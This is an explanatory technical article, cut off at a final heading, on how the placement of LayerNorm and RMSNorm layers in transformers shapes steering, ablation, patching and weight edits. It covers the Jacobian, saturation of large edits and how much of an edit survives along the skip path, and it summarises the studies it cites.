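# How the placement of normalization layers affects interventions on transformers

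## What is a normalization layer, and where can it sit in a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token, and then passes through a series of updates from sublayers. Attention sublayers bring in information from other positions, while MLP sublayers, which are small feedforward networks, work on one position at a time. Each sublayer, or branch, reads the stream, computes a vector of the same width and adds it to the stream. The skip path is the route that carries the stream past a sublayer instead of through it. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score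 for every token in the vocabulary. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose 7-billion-parameter version has a stream 4,096 numbers wide and 64 sublayers.

To understand or control a transformer, researchers often add a vector to its residual stream, switch off an attention head or rewrite a weight matrix, and observe how the output changes. Normalization layers make these edits harder to follow than they would be on a skip path that only adds. These layers divide a vector by a number computed from that same vector, so an edit also changes the divisor, which rescales everything else in the vector. Where these layers sit varies between designs and determines which vectors are divided.

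### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two formulas cover almost all language models. For a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 .$$

It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's own coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Then it multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain $\gamma$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$ (the symbol $\odot$ means coordinate by coordinate). The constant $\epsilon$, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at about $10^{-5}$, only prevents a division by zero. RMSNorm drops the subtraction and the bias:

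$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}} .$$

The denominator is the normalization scale. The model computes it separately for each token at every normalization layer, whereas the gain and bias are fixed after training. Dividing by it is the only nonlinear step in either formula. The other steps are simple enough to fold into neighbouring weight matrices without changing what the model computes.

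With a gain of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector (4, 2, 0, 2), which is 2, and divides by its standard deviation, about 1.41, to give roughly (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, about 2.45, and gives roughly (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates, and doubling the input changes neither of them. More generally, *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) writes both operations as $\sqrt d$ times a vector of length one, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Multiplying the input by any positive number therefore has no effect, so the output depends on the input's direction but not its length. The two formulas agree whenever the coordinates already average to zero, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) notes.

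Most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) attributes this to efficiency, since RMSNorm's inventors had reported in 2019 that subtracting the mean took computing time and did little for quality.

Overlooking the gain can be a mistake. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found gains of up to about 82 on single coordinates in the last normalization layer of Google's Gemma 2. When the researchers passed their emotion vectors through that layer before reading off which tokens each vector favoured, several of the lists filled up with word fragments. Gemma 2 also stores its gain as an offset from one, so the multiplier is $1+\gamma$ (*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, 2025), and treating the stored numbers as the gain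 itself gives the wrong rescaling.

### Four placements

Write $F$ for a sublayer and $N$ for a normalization of either type. One update of the stream $x$ then takes one of these forms:

| Placement | New value of the stream | Normalizes the skip path? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x+F(N(x))$ | No | GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI), Llama (Meta), Gemma 1 (Google) |
| Post-norm | $N(x+F(x))$ | Yes | The original transformer and BERT (both Google) |
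| Output norm | $x+N(F(x))$ | No | OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Sandwich norm | $x+N(F(N(x)))$ | No | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 (Google) |

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input, and the stream itself stays unnormalized. A post-norm model adds the sublayer's output to the stream and then normalizes the sum. An output norm fixes the size of the sublayer's output before it is added to the stream, but leaves the sublayer's input at the stream's raw scale. Sandwich norm normalizes both the input and the output.

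Models that do not normalize the skip path have one more normalization, the final norm, between the last sublayer and the unembedding. A post-norm model does not need it because its last sublayer already ends in a normalization. So in either case, any edit to the stream passes through at least one normalization before it reaches the output. *GeoNorm* (2026) notes that in pre-norm models with RMSNorm, shrinking the finished stream by any positive factor does not change the output of the final norm.

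### Why the placement changed

The original 2017 transformer normalized the sum of the stream and the sublayer's output, a formula that *KiteNorm* (2026) restates. BERT, a text encoder from 2018, kept this arrangement. Deep post-norm models proved hard to train because of the gradient, the signal that runs backwards through the network during training and determines how much each weight changes. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) shows that pre-norm normalization acts only on the part of the gradient that comes through the sublayer and leaves the part on the skip path unchanged, whereas post-norm normalization acts on both parts.

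Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, estimate that each post-norm step divides the gradient on the skip path by about $\sqrt2$ at the start of training. This is because the stream and the sublayer's output are then of similar size and point in unrelated directions, so their sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long as either, and the normalization divides by that factor. Over $L$ sublayers, the gradient shrinks by a factor of $2^{L/2}$, which is roughly four billion for 64 sublayers. The estimate covers only the skip path, though, and *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* adds that the whole gradient dies away only if the sublayers' own gradients fail to compensate.

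*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) looks at the rank of the gradient instead of its size. The rank is roughly the number of independent directions of change that still get through from input to output. In untrained stacks of feedforward blocks, rank fell with depth as fast under post-norm as with no normalization, but it levelled off under pre-norm and output norm. Networks whose rank had collapsed also failed to learn a simple image-classification task. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the problem comes from normalization on the skip path.

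OpenAI's GPT-2 moved the normalization to the sublayer's input in 2019, an arrangement called pre-norm, and GPT-3, PaLM and Llama did the same. Everett still calls it the canonical architecture in 2026. But pre-norm doesn't limit the size of a sublayer's output, and the residual stream grows with depth as these outputs add up, sometimes enough to destabilize training.

Normalizing the sublayer's output is a remedy that dates from 2021. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) credits sandwich norm to Ding and colleagues, and Walsh and colleagues credit the output-only version to Liu and colleagues. Large open models adopted both in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the purpose as "to stabilize training". OLMo 2 moved its normalization from the inputs to the outputs for the same purpose. It also added QK-norm, which separately normalizes the queries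 and keys, the vectors attention uses to compute how strongly one position draws on another.

The best controlled evidence that the extra norm helps comes from *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained post-norm, pre-norm and sandwich models on the same 30 billion tokens, at three sizes with five random seeds each. At 1.5 billion parameters, the evaluation loss was 5.38 for post-norm, 3.29 for pre-norm and 3.18 for sandwich norm. Five of the fifteen pre-norm runs diverged, compared with one post-norm run and no sandwich runs. This difference in stability is hard to dismiss, even though the models are small by present standards and the sandwich recipe also normalizes the embeddings, which brought a slight gain in a separate test.

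### What open models of 2026 use

No single placement has become standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandwich arrangement, which its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) had kept from Gemma 2. The largest Gemma 4 model led the open dense models on the Arena leaderboard in June 2026, so competitive models do use this arrangement. Gemma 4 also adds a scalar multiplier at each block to keep activations within the range of 16-bit arithmetic. If such a multiplier acts on the stream itself, it rescales any earlier edit along with the rest of the stream. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another sandwich model, in which the gain of each output norm starts at $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Each sublayer in a deep model therefore adds only a small update to the stream at the start of training.

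DeepSeek-V4 departs further from the textbook design by replacing the single residual stream with several parallel ones (DeepSeek, 2026). Before each sublayer, the model blends the streams into one input. Afterwards, it mixes the streams with one another and adds the sublayer's output to each in a learned proportion. Details that DeepSeek's report leaves open follow DeepSeek-V3, which is a pre-norm model. But the skip path now multiplies the set of streams by a matrix whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. This preserves the sum over the streams, but an edit to one stream spreads to the others.

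Gemma 1 is pre-norm and Gemma 2 is not, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of placement. According to Google, Gemma 2 also introduced deeper networks, attention that alternates between local and global, a cap on the logits and, for the two smaller sizes, training by distillation from a larger model. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) nevertheless treats the pair as an experiment on placement and calls the comparison "uniquely clean". The paper also tested whether any direction of the stream fades out as the stream moves through the blocks, and placement alone does not explain the results. Gemma 1, 2 and 3 passed and Gemma 4 failed, although Gemma 4 has the same placement as Gemma 2 and 3.

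### KEEL and the return of post-norm

Some designers have not given up on post-norm. One compromise, HybridNorm, uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the MLP. In the tests of *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* it did well at 1.2 billion parameters and then diverged at 3 billion. Chen and Wei, at ByteDance, went further with an architecture named KEEL, whose update is

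$$x\;\leftarrow\;N\big(\alpha x+F(N(x))\big),$$

with $\alpha$ equal to the total number of sublayers. The large multiplier makes the old contents of the stream dominate the sum. Each normalization then shrinks the gradient on the skip path by only a tiny fraction, and the product over all sublayers stays close to one however deep the model is. KEEL trained stably at more than 1,000 layers and beat pre-norm at every depth tested from 64 layers to 1,024.

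Chen and Wei classify KEEL as post-norm, although it normalizes the sublayer's input as pre-norm does. They argue that the sublayer receives normalized input under either scheme, because a pre-norm model has a norm directly before the sublayer and a post-norm model has one at the end of the previous sublayer. The designs differ in whether the skip path carries a normalized signal. This is also the right distinction for anyone who edits activations. A vector added to the stream of a pre-norm, output-norm or sandwich model is not normalized on the skip path until the final norm, whereas in the original transformer or KEEL it is normalized after every sublayer.

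### A confusion of names

The literature uses "post-norm" for two placements. In the original transformer, it means a norm applied after the addition, $N(x+F(x))$. Google's reports describe Gemma 2, 3 and 4 as having both "pre-norm" and "post-norm", but there "post-norm" means a norm on the sublayer's output, before the addition. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) follows Google's usage when it removes Gemma 3's "post-normalisation" to see what changes. A reader who knows only the original meaning would think the experiment altered the skip path, but it altered only what the sublayers add to it. It is safer to reserve "post-norm" for the original placement and call a norm on the sublayer's output an "output norm", as Everett does.

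The term "Peri-LN" causes a smaller confusion. Kim and colleagues coined it for sandwich norm and count both Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups them the same way. But OLMo 2 normalizes only outputs, according to its own report. Kim and colleagues defend the label in an appendix by arguing that QK-norm serves as an input norm, and in their trials the OLMo 2 arrangement trained about as well as the full sandwich. That may be a fair approximation for training, but not for interventions, because QK-norm covers only the queries and keys. The values, which are the vectors that attention passes from one position to another, still come from the unnormalized residual stream, and so does the input to the MLP.

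### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights to see or control what the model does. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations at one or more layers to shift behaviour, for instance towards more refusals or a different tone. Researchers often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, and they choose a coefficient to set its strength.

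*Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. A narrower version removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. *Activation patching* runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If the answer flips, the copied activation carried information that matters to the answer.

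A *weight edit* changes the model's parameters, so it affects every input and needs no extra code at run time. One common edit changes each matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has no component along a chosen direction.

The *direct effect* of a component is the part of its influence on the output that doesn't pass through any later sublayer. In a pre-norm model, this part follows the skip path to the final norm and then the unembedding. Because the path includes a normalization, researchers often compute the direct effect with a frozen scale, which means holding the normalization scale at its value from the unedited run.

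### Four sites for an edit

"Add this vector at layer 12" is an incomplete instruction, because a single sublayer offers up to four places to add it.

An edit to the residual stream reaches the sublayers that follow and also continues along the skip path. How strongly it affects those sublayers depends on the length of the residual vector at that point, because the next normalization layer divides the whole vector, including the edit, by its length.

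An edit after a sublayer's input norm changes only that sublayer's input, so it affects later sublayers only through that sublayer's output. The norm doesn't rescale the added vector, so the same coefficient can have quite a different effect here than on the residual stream. Pre-norm and sandwich models have this site. OLMo 2 lacks it because its sublayers read the stream directly.

If a researcher edits a branch's output before its output norm, the norm rescales the edited output. Multiplying the entire output by three there therefore changes nothing downstream. If the researcher adds a vector, the norm rescales the sum of the vector and the original output. An edit made after the output norm enters the stream at exactly the size the researcher chose. Pre-norm models have no output norm, so the two sites are the same. A post-norm model adds the branch's output to the stream without normalizing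 it first, then normalizes the sum, which rescales the stream and the edit together.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) shows that the difference between the last two sites can greatly affect measurements of what each attention head contributes. The study split the attention output of OLMo 3 into the contributions of single heads and checked whether they added up to what had entered the stream. Before the output norm, their sum was too large, with a reconstruction score of 3.05 where 1 is correct. Multiplying each contribution by the gain over the root mean square, $\gamma/\mathrm{rms}$, brought the score to 0.9999. Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, scored 1.0008 with no correction. The study's main patching result was the same with and without the correction.

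Gemma 2 requires two such factors. The decomposition in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* divides what a head carries from token $j$ to token $i$ by the root mean square of the stream at $j$, where the head reads, and by the root mean square of the whole attention output at $i$, where the head writes. The second divisor depends on all the heads together, so changing one head before the output norm also changes how much each of the others contributes to the stream.

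## What happens to an added vector when it passes through a normalization?

Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to an activation $x$, and the sum then passes through an RMSNorm layer. Adding $\delta$ also changes the root mean square that the layer divides by, so the output does not simply shift by a fixed multiple of $\delta$. For a small edit, the derivative of the normalization gives a good approximation of the change in the output. A large edit behaves quite differently and requires the exact formula.

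The arithmetic is the same in every placement, and only $x$ differs. $x$ is the stream for an input norm or the final norm, the sublayer's output for an output norm, and the sum of the stream and the sublayer's output for post-norm.

### Small edits

Write $\rho$ for the root mean square of $x$ and ignore the small constant $\epsilon$. Coordinate $i$ of the output is then $\gamma_i x_i/\rho$. Adding $\delta$ changes $x_i$ by $\delta_i$, and it changes $\rho$ by approximately $x^\top\delta/(d\rho)$. Combining the two changes gives

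$$N(x+\delta)-N(x)\;\approx\;\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1\rho\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\rho^2}\right)\delta .$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Its factors apply to the edit from right to left. Since $d\rho^2$ is the squared length of $x$, the bracket removes the part of the edit that points along $x$. This part only changes the length of $x$, which doesn't affect RMSNorm's output. The factor $1/\rho$ divides what remains by the normalization scale, so the same edit has a smaller effect on a longer activation. Finally, the gain rescales each coordinate.

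Suppose $x=(3,4,0,0)$ and the gain is 1, so $\rho=2.5$. The edit (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) points along $x$ and has no effect on the output. An edit of 1 on the third coordinate is at right angles to $x$ and comes out as about 0.4 on that coordinate. An edit of 1 on the first coordinate is partly along $x$ and partly at right angles to it. To first order, it raises the first output by about 0.26 and lowers the second by about 0.19, even though the edit didn't change the second coordinate of $x$.

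In a pre-norm model, normalization removes the part of the added vector along $x$ only from the sublayer's input. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) points out that the skip path preserves this part and carries it forward. The paper also tests how well a linear approximation holds in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen by perturbing one token's embedding by different amounts. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance grew as the size of the initial perturbation to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, which is almost exact proportionality through attention, MLPs and normalizations together. This result applies to small perturbations, but researchers often choose steering vectors that are not small.

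*KiteNorm* derives a bound on LayerNorm's Jacobian to explain vanishing gradients. The same bound applies to small edits, so LayerNorm can multiply a small edit's length by at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sigma$, where $\gamma_i$ are the layer's gains and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activation's coordinates. A single large gain can therefore raise the limit for the whole layer, even if most edits stay far below it.

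Leaving out $\epsilon$ rarely matters. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps it in the LayerNorm formula and finds that the part of the edit along the activation shrinks by a large factor instead of vanishing. If the coordinates have a variance of 1 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 remains. Half of it remains only when the variance is as small as $\epsilon$.

### What centring adds

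Geometrically, LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean is a projection that removes whatever part of the vector points along (1, 1, …, 1), as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows. The Jacobian therefore gains one more factor, which *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes out separately:

$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1\sigma\left(I-\frac{\tilde x\tilde x^\top}{d\sigma^2}\right)\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{d}\right),$$

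where $\tilde x$ is $x$ minus its mean and $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector. An edit thus loses two directions instead of one. Adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect under LayerNorm, however large the number, whereas under RMSNorm it usually does.

Centring also spreads an edit to one coordinate across all the others. With four coordinates, an edit of (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25) before the division. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, each of the other coordinates would shift by only 1/4,096, so for most purposes the two normalizations have nearly the same effect on such an edit. Their effects differ more for a steering vector with a large mean, because LayerNorm removes the mean.

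### Large edits saturate

The linear formula holds the scale at its old value apart from a first-order correction, and that fails once the edit is about as long as the activation. Take $x=(3,4,0,0)$ again and add $\alpha$ on the third axis. The vector now has length $\sqrt{25+\alpha^2}$, so the exact output on that axis is

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{25+\alpha^2}} .$$

| Edit $\alpha$ | Angle by which $x$ turns | Output on the edited axis | Linear estimate | Outputs on the first two axes |
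|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 | 1.20 and 1.60 |
| 1 | 11° | 0.39 | 0.4 | 1.18 and 1.57 |
| 5 | 45° | 1.41 | 2 | 0.85 and 1.13 |
| 50 | 84° | 1.99 | 20 | 0.12 and 0.16 |

At $\alpha=1$ the linear estimate is off by about 2%. At $\alpha=50$ it is ten times too large, because the output on the edited axis cannot exceed 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. Raising $\alpha$ from 50 to 500 would increase that output by less than 0.01.

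The last column shows that the other axes shrink as the edited axis grows, because the output always has length 2 here. At $\alpha=50$ they keep only a tenth of the values they would have without the edit, although the edit did not change the underlying numbers 3 and 4. In general, if the edit is at right angles to $x$ and turns it by an angle $\theta$, then before the gain is applied, the edited direction has size $\sqrt d\sin\theta$ and everything else shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$. A strong edit to the stream therefore adds the steering direction to a sublayer's input and also suppresses the rest of that input. An edit that shortens the vector enlarges the rest, so removing a component can also rescale the others.

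A vector added after the input norm escapes all this, so an edit of 50 reaches the sublayer as 50.

The effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation's, so a steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that activation lengths vary so much with depth and between model families that a fixed coefficient would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. The paper therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length and tries values from 0 to 1. For a steering vector at right angles to the activation, a value of 1 corresponds to the 45° row of the table, where normalization shrinks the rest of the activation by 29%.

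Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as the strength $\alpha$ of an added vector $\alpha v$ grows, a pre-norm transformer's next-token probabilities approach the same distribution for every prompt. The skip path carries $\alpha v$ to the final norm. Every later sublayer reads a normalized input, so its output stays within a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes. When $\alpha$ is large enough, $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else in the stream, and the final norm's output is close to the normalized steering vector. The argument extends to output-norm and sandwich models, since an output norm also bounds what each sublayer can add.

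Their measurements fit this limit on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer GPT to Llama 2 and Qwen 3 and including two sandwich models from the Gemma 3 family. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose as the steering coefficient moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens were mostly words for the steered concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics.

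The plateau in cross-entropy is better evidence of normalization than the plateau in the concept's presence. The paper's simplified model has no normalization, but the concept's presence still levels off there because probabilities cannot exceed one. Cross-entropy in that model would keep rising in proportion to the strength of the added vector, whereas in the real models it levelled off.

### Normalization can compute

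Saturation is nonlinear, so a network can use it for computations that people usually attribute to the MLP's activation function. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, demonstrates two such operations. If a network stretches the data along one direction and then normalizes, most points bunch up at the two ends of that direction. This approximates the sign function and could turn a range of temperatures into "hot" and "cold". If the network shifts the data before normalizing, the data fold over, which approximates an absolute value and could separate very hot and very cold temperatures from ordinary ones. A network three units wide, with normalization as its only nonlinear step, learned to separate two interlocking spirals. Conjecture also reports that a network of this kind can learn to recognize handwritten digits.

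*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with a small example. The task is exclusive-or, which puts (0,0) and (1,1) in one class and (0,1) and (1,0) in the other. No linear function can do this. Rotating the four points by 45° and replacing their second coordinate with the constant 0.5 puts the first class at (0, 0.5) and the second at (±0.71, 0.5). Dividing each point by its length then moves the first class to (0, 1) and the second to (±0.82, 0.58). The second coordinate, which was the same for all four points before the division, now differs between the classes.

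This uses the shrinkage shown in the table above. A large positive or negative value on one axis shrinks the constant on the other. Ni and colleagues also prove that linear maps and LayerNorm alone, with three neurons per layer, can reproduce any assignment of labels to $m$ samples if the number of layers grows in proportion to $m$.

These constructions show what normalization can compute, but not that trained language models rely on it, since transformers can also compute with MLPs and attention. Still, we can't assume on principle that the scale is a harmless constant. If a model has stored information in the ratio of a component to the vector's total length, an edit in an unrelated direction will disturb that information.

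### The case for preserving length

RMSNorm keeps an activation's direction but discards its length, so some researchers rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) was an early method of this type, which reflects unwanted activations across a plane that separates good from bad behaviour and then adjusts the angle. A reflection preserves length, as a rotation does, but takes much less computation in thousands of dimensions.

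Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, make the fullest argument for steering by rotation. Activations grow longer with depth, so a coefficient tuned for one layer fails at another, while a given angle is the same change of direction at every layer. They also observe that adding a vector before a normalization already amounts to rotating the next sublayer's input. Addition can only turn the activation towards the added vector, not past it, whereas an explicit rotation can turn it through any angle.

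Their own method rotates activations after the input norm, where the case for preserving length is strongest. An edit that changed the length there would give the sublayer an input of a size that rarely occurred in training. The argument is weaker on the residual stream because normalization removes the change in length before the next sublayer, although the skip path still carries it forward.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of steering for safety, provides some experimental support. In its experiments, a length-preserving rotation worked better on harmful prompts than a matched additive update. But the two methods also moved the activations in different patterns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

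### Testing angle and length separately

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, ran the test that does isolate it. They steered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and (twice) sentiment. Every edit went into the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model. For each dataset they took one concept direction, the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples, and measured an activation's alignment with it by the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the *concept score*. Six methods then used the same direction in different ways:

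| Method | Keeps the activation's length? | Gives every token the same concept score? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | Yes | No |
| Add the vector with a strength chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotate to a target score | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotate to a target score, then rescale the length | No | Yes |

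Before steering anything, they tested whether the direction or the length of an activation encodes a concept. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to recognize each concept from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length one, or from the length alone. Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. For instance, probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 92.5% on one sentiment dataset with full activations and 92.4% with normalized ones. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For these concepts, at least, the information is in the direction, as Vu and Nguyen assumed.

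That does not make length irrelevant to steering. In the most direct test, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a target score and then multiplied their length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They recorded the change in the task score, and also perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, as a multiple of its value without steering:

| Target score | Perplexity multiple, length kept | Perplexity multiple, length × 1.2 | Task change in points, length kept | Task change in points, length × 1.2 |
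|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a target of 0.7, the extra 20% of length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the longest setting did best in all 70 runs, so strictly preserving length was clearly not the best choice there. But perplexity was still 84 times normal, which means the model was too badly damaged for the edit to be useful. A target of 0.3 already gave most of the benefit to the task, and changing the length there made almost no difference. The sweep stopped at 1.2 times the original length, so the best length for strong edits may be greater.

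Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can hold the context as well as the steered concept. The Jacobian points to a more specific possibility. All seven models normalize the input of each sublayer, so the attention sublayer right after the edit receives practically the same input whatever the activation's length. Length must therefore have its effect through the skip path, where the outputs of later sublayers are smaller relative to a longer activation, so their responses to a distorted input do less damage. Nobody has tested this explanation against Aparin and Gaintseva's.

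The study's other comparisons give mixed evidence about the effect of length. Choosing an additive strength for each token gives the same directions as rotating to a target score, but leaves the activation longer, by about 40% at a score of 0.7 if it started at right angles to the concept. As expected, it preserved fluency and general knowledge much better at high scores. But restoring the length after adding one fixed vector to every token hardly changed the results. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserves length exactly, yet at high strengths it did far more harm than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length. How the rotation varies from token to token evidently matters as well.

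### Uneven lengths in Gemma 2

Adding a fixed vector turns short activations further than long ones, so its effect is uneven wherever lengths vary. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation at the last token of the prompt by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean. Across ten text datasets, it ranged from 17% to 88% in Gemma 2 and from 4% to 15% in the Llama and Qwen models. If the variation is 50%, a vector of average activation length, added at right angles to each activation, turns an activation one standard deviation shorter than average by 63° and an activation one standard deviation longer than average by 34°. If the variation is 8%, the angles are 47° and 43°.

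The study's main text presents Gemma's "post-norm architecture", meaning its output norms, as a hypothesis for the difference, but the appendix states it as fact. The experiments did not test it. Gemma 2 was the only sandwich model in the set, and it differs from the others in its training and in many other ways. The mechanism is also unclear, because an output norm gives every update the same length before applying the gain. The variation would have to come from the gains, the embeddings or how the updates line up. On generated text, Gemma 2 was less variable than the pre-norm base version of Llama 3.1, at 21% compared with 90%.

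Whatever its cause, the variation is a good reason to set steering strength by angle in Gemma 2. Holding the length fixed is a separate choice that the variation does not justify.

The study included no models with only output norms or with post-norm, and the arithmetic differs for both. In OLMo 2, which has only output norms, a change in length reaches the sublayers directly because no input norm removes it. In a post-norm model, if the edit is made just before the normalization, any difference in length is removed from the skip path too, so rotating to a target score and adding a vector to reach the same score become the same intervention.

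## How much of an edit survives to later layers under each placement?

After a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream, every later sublayer adds its own output. As these outputs accumulate, the edit makes up less of the stream, so it is smaller after normalization. The edit's *share*, its length divided by the length of the whole stream, is a convenient measure of this.

Two simplifying assumptions make the share easy to follow. The first is that later sublayers produce the same outputs as they would have without the edit. The second is that each output is perpendicular to the stream, which is close to true in an untrained model because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Neither assumption holds in trained models, but the simple case separates the effect of the placement from that of the sublayers.

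### Dilution along the skip path

A pre-norm, output-norm or sandwich model adds a sublayer's output $f$ to the stream $x$ and leaves the edit as it was. The stream's length changes from $\|x\|$ to $\|x+f\|$, so the update multiplies the edit's share by

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\|x+f\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\|f\|/\|x\|)^2}} .$$

The right-hand side uses the right-angle assumption. A post-norm model also divides the sum by its normalization scale, but this shrinks the edit and everything else in the sum by the same factor, so the share stays the same apart from the effects of the learned gain and the projection described in the previous section. The formula is therefore the same in every design, and the placement matters only through the ratio $\|f\|/\|x\|$ and how it changes with depth.

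Suppose the stream and every update have length 1, and each update is orthogonal to the stream. If updates accumulate in the stream, its squared length rises by 1 with each one. After twelve updates its length is $\sqrt{13}$, and the edit's share of the stream has fallen to $1/\sqrt{13}\approx0.28$ of its original value. A post-norm model resets the stream to length 1 after each update, so every new update is as long as the stream it is added to. The edit's share therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time, and after twelve updates it is $2^{-6}\approx0.016$ of its original value.

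| Updates after the edit | Share kept if the stream accumulates | Share kept if post-norm resets the length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.0000000002 |

Chen and Wei found the same factor of $\sqrt2$ for the gradient, which travels along the skip path in the opposite direction.

Under either placement, later layers dilute an edit at the same rate as everything else that was in the stream when the edit was made. If a steering vector is half as long as the original activation, it is still half as long as what remains of that activation twelve updates later. The edit shrinks only relative to what later layers add to the stream.

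A network without any normalization dilutes an edit as fast as a post-norm network does, so the rapid loss does not require normalization on the skip path. Everett proves that, with ReLU activations and no biases, the streams of the two networks point in the same direction at every depth if their weights are the same. Without normalization, the sublayers' outputs grow in proportion to the stream they read, so $\|f\|/\|x\|$ stays constant. The edit never shrinks in this network, but its share of the stream falls geometrically as the stream grows.

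KEEL multiplies the old stream by a large factor before adding each update. With twelve sublayers and updates of length 1, each update is only a twelfth as long as the stream it joins, so an edit keeps 96% of its share of the stream after all twelve. That is more than three times what it keeps in a stream that simply accumulates updates.

Everett's measurements on untrained networks fit the calculation. In stacks of 384 feedforward blocks, a stream that began with a root mean square of 1 ended at about 14.5 under pre-norm, about 19.7 with output norms and 1.00 under post-norm. If the sublayers ignored it, an edit made at the start would keep about 7% of its original share of the stream under pre-norm and 5% with output norms. The output-norm figure is slightly lower because ReLU halves the squared length of a pre-norm block's output, whereas an output norm restores the full length. By the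 same arithmetic, the edit would keep about $10^{-34}$ of its share under post-norm, which is effectively zero.

### How the stream grows in trained models

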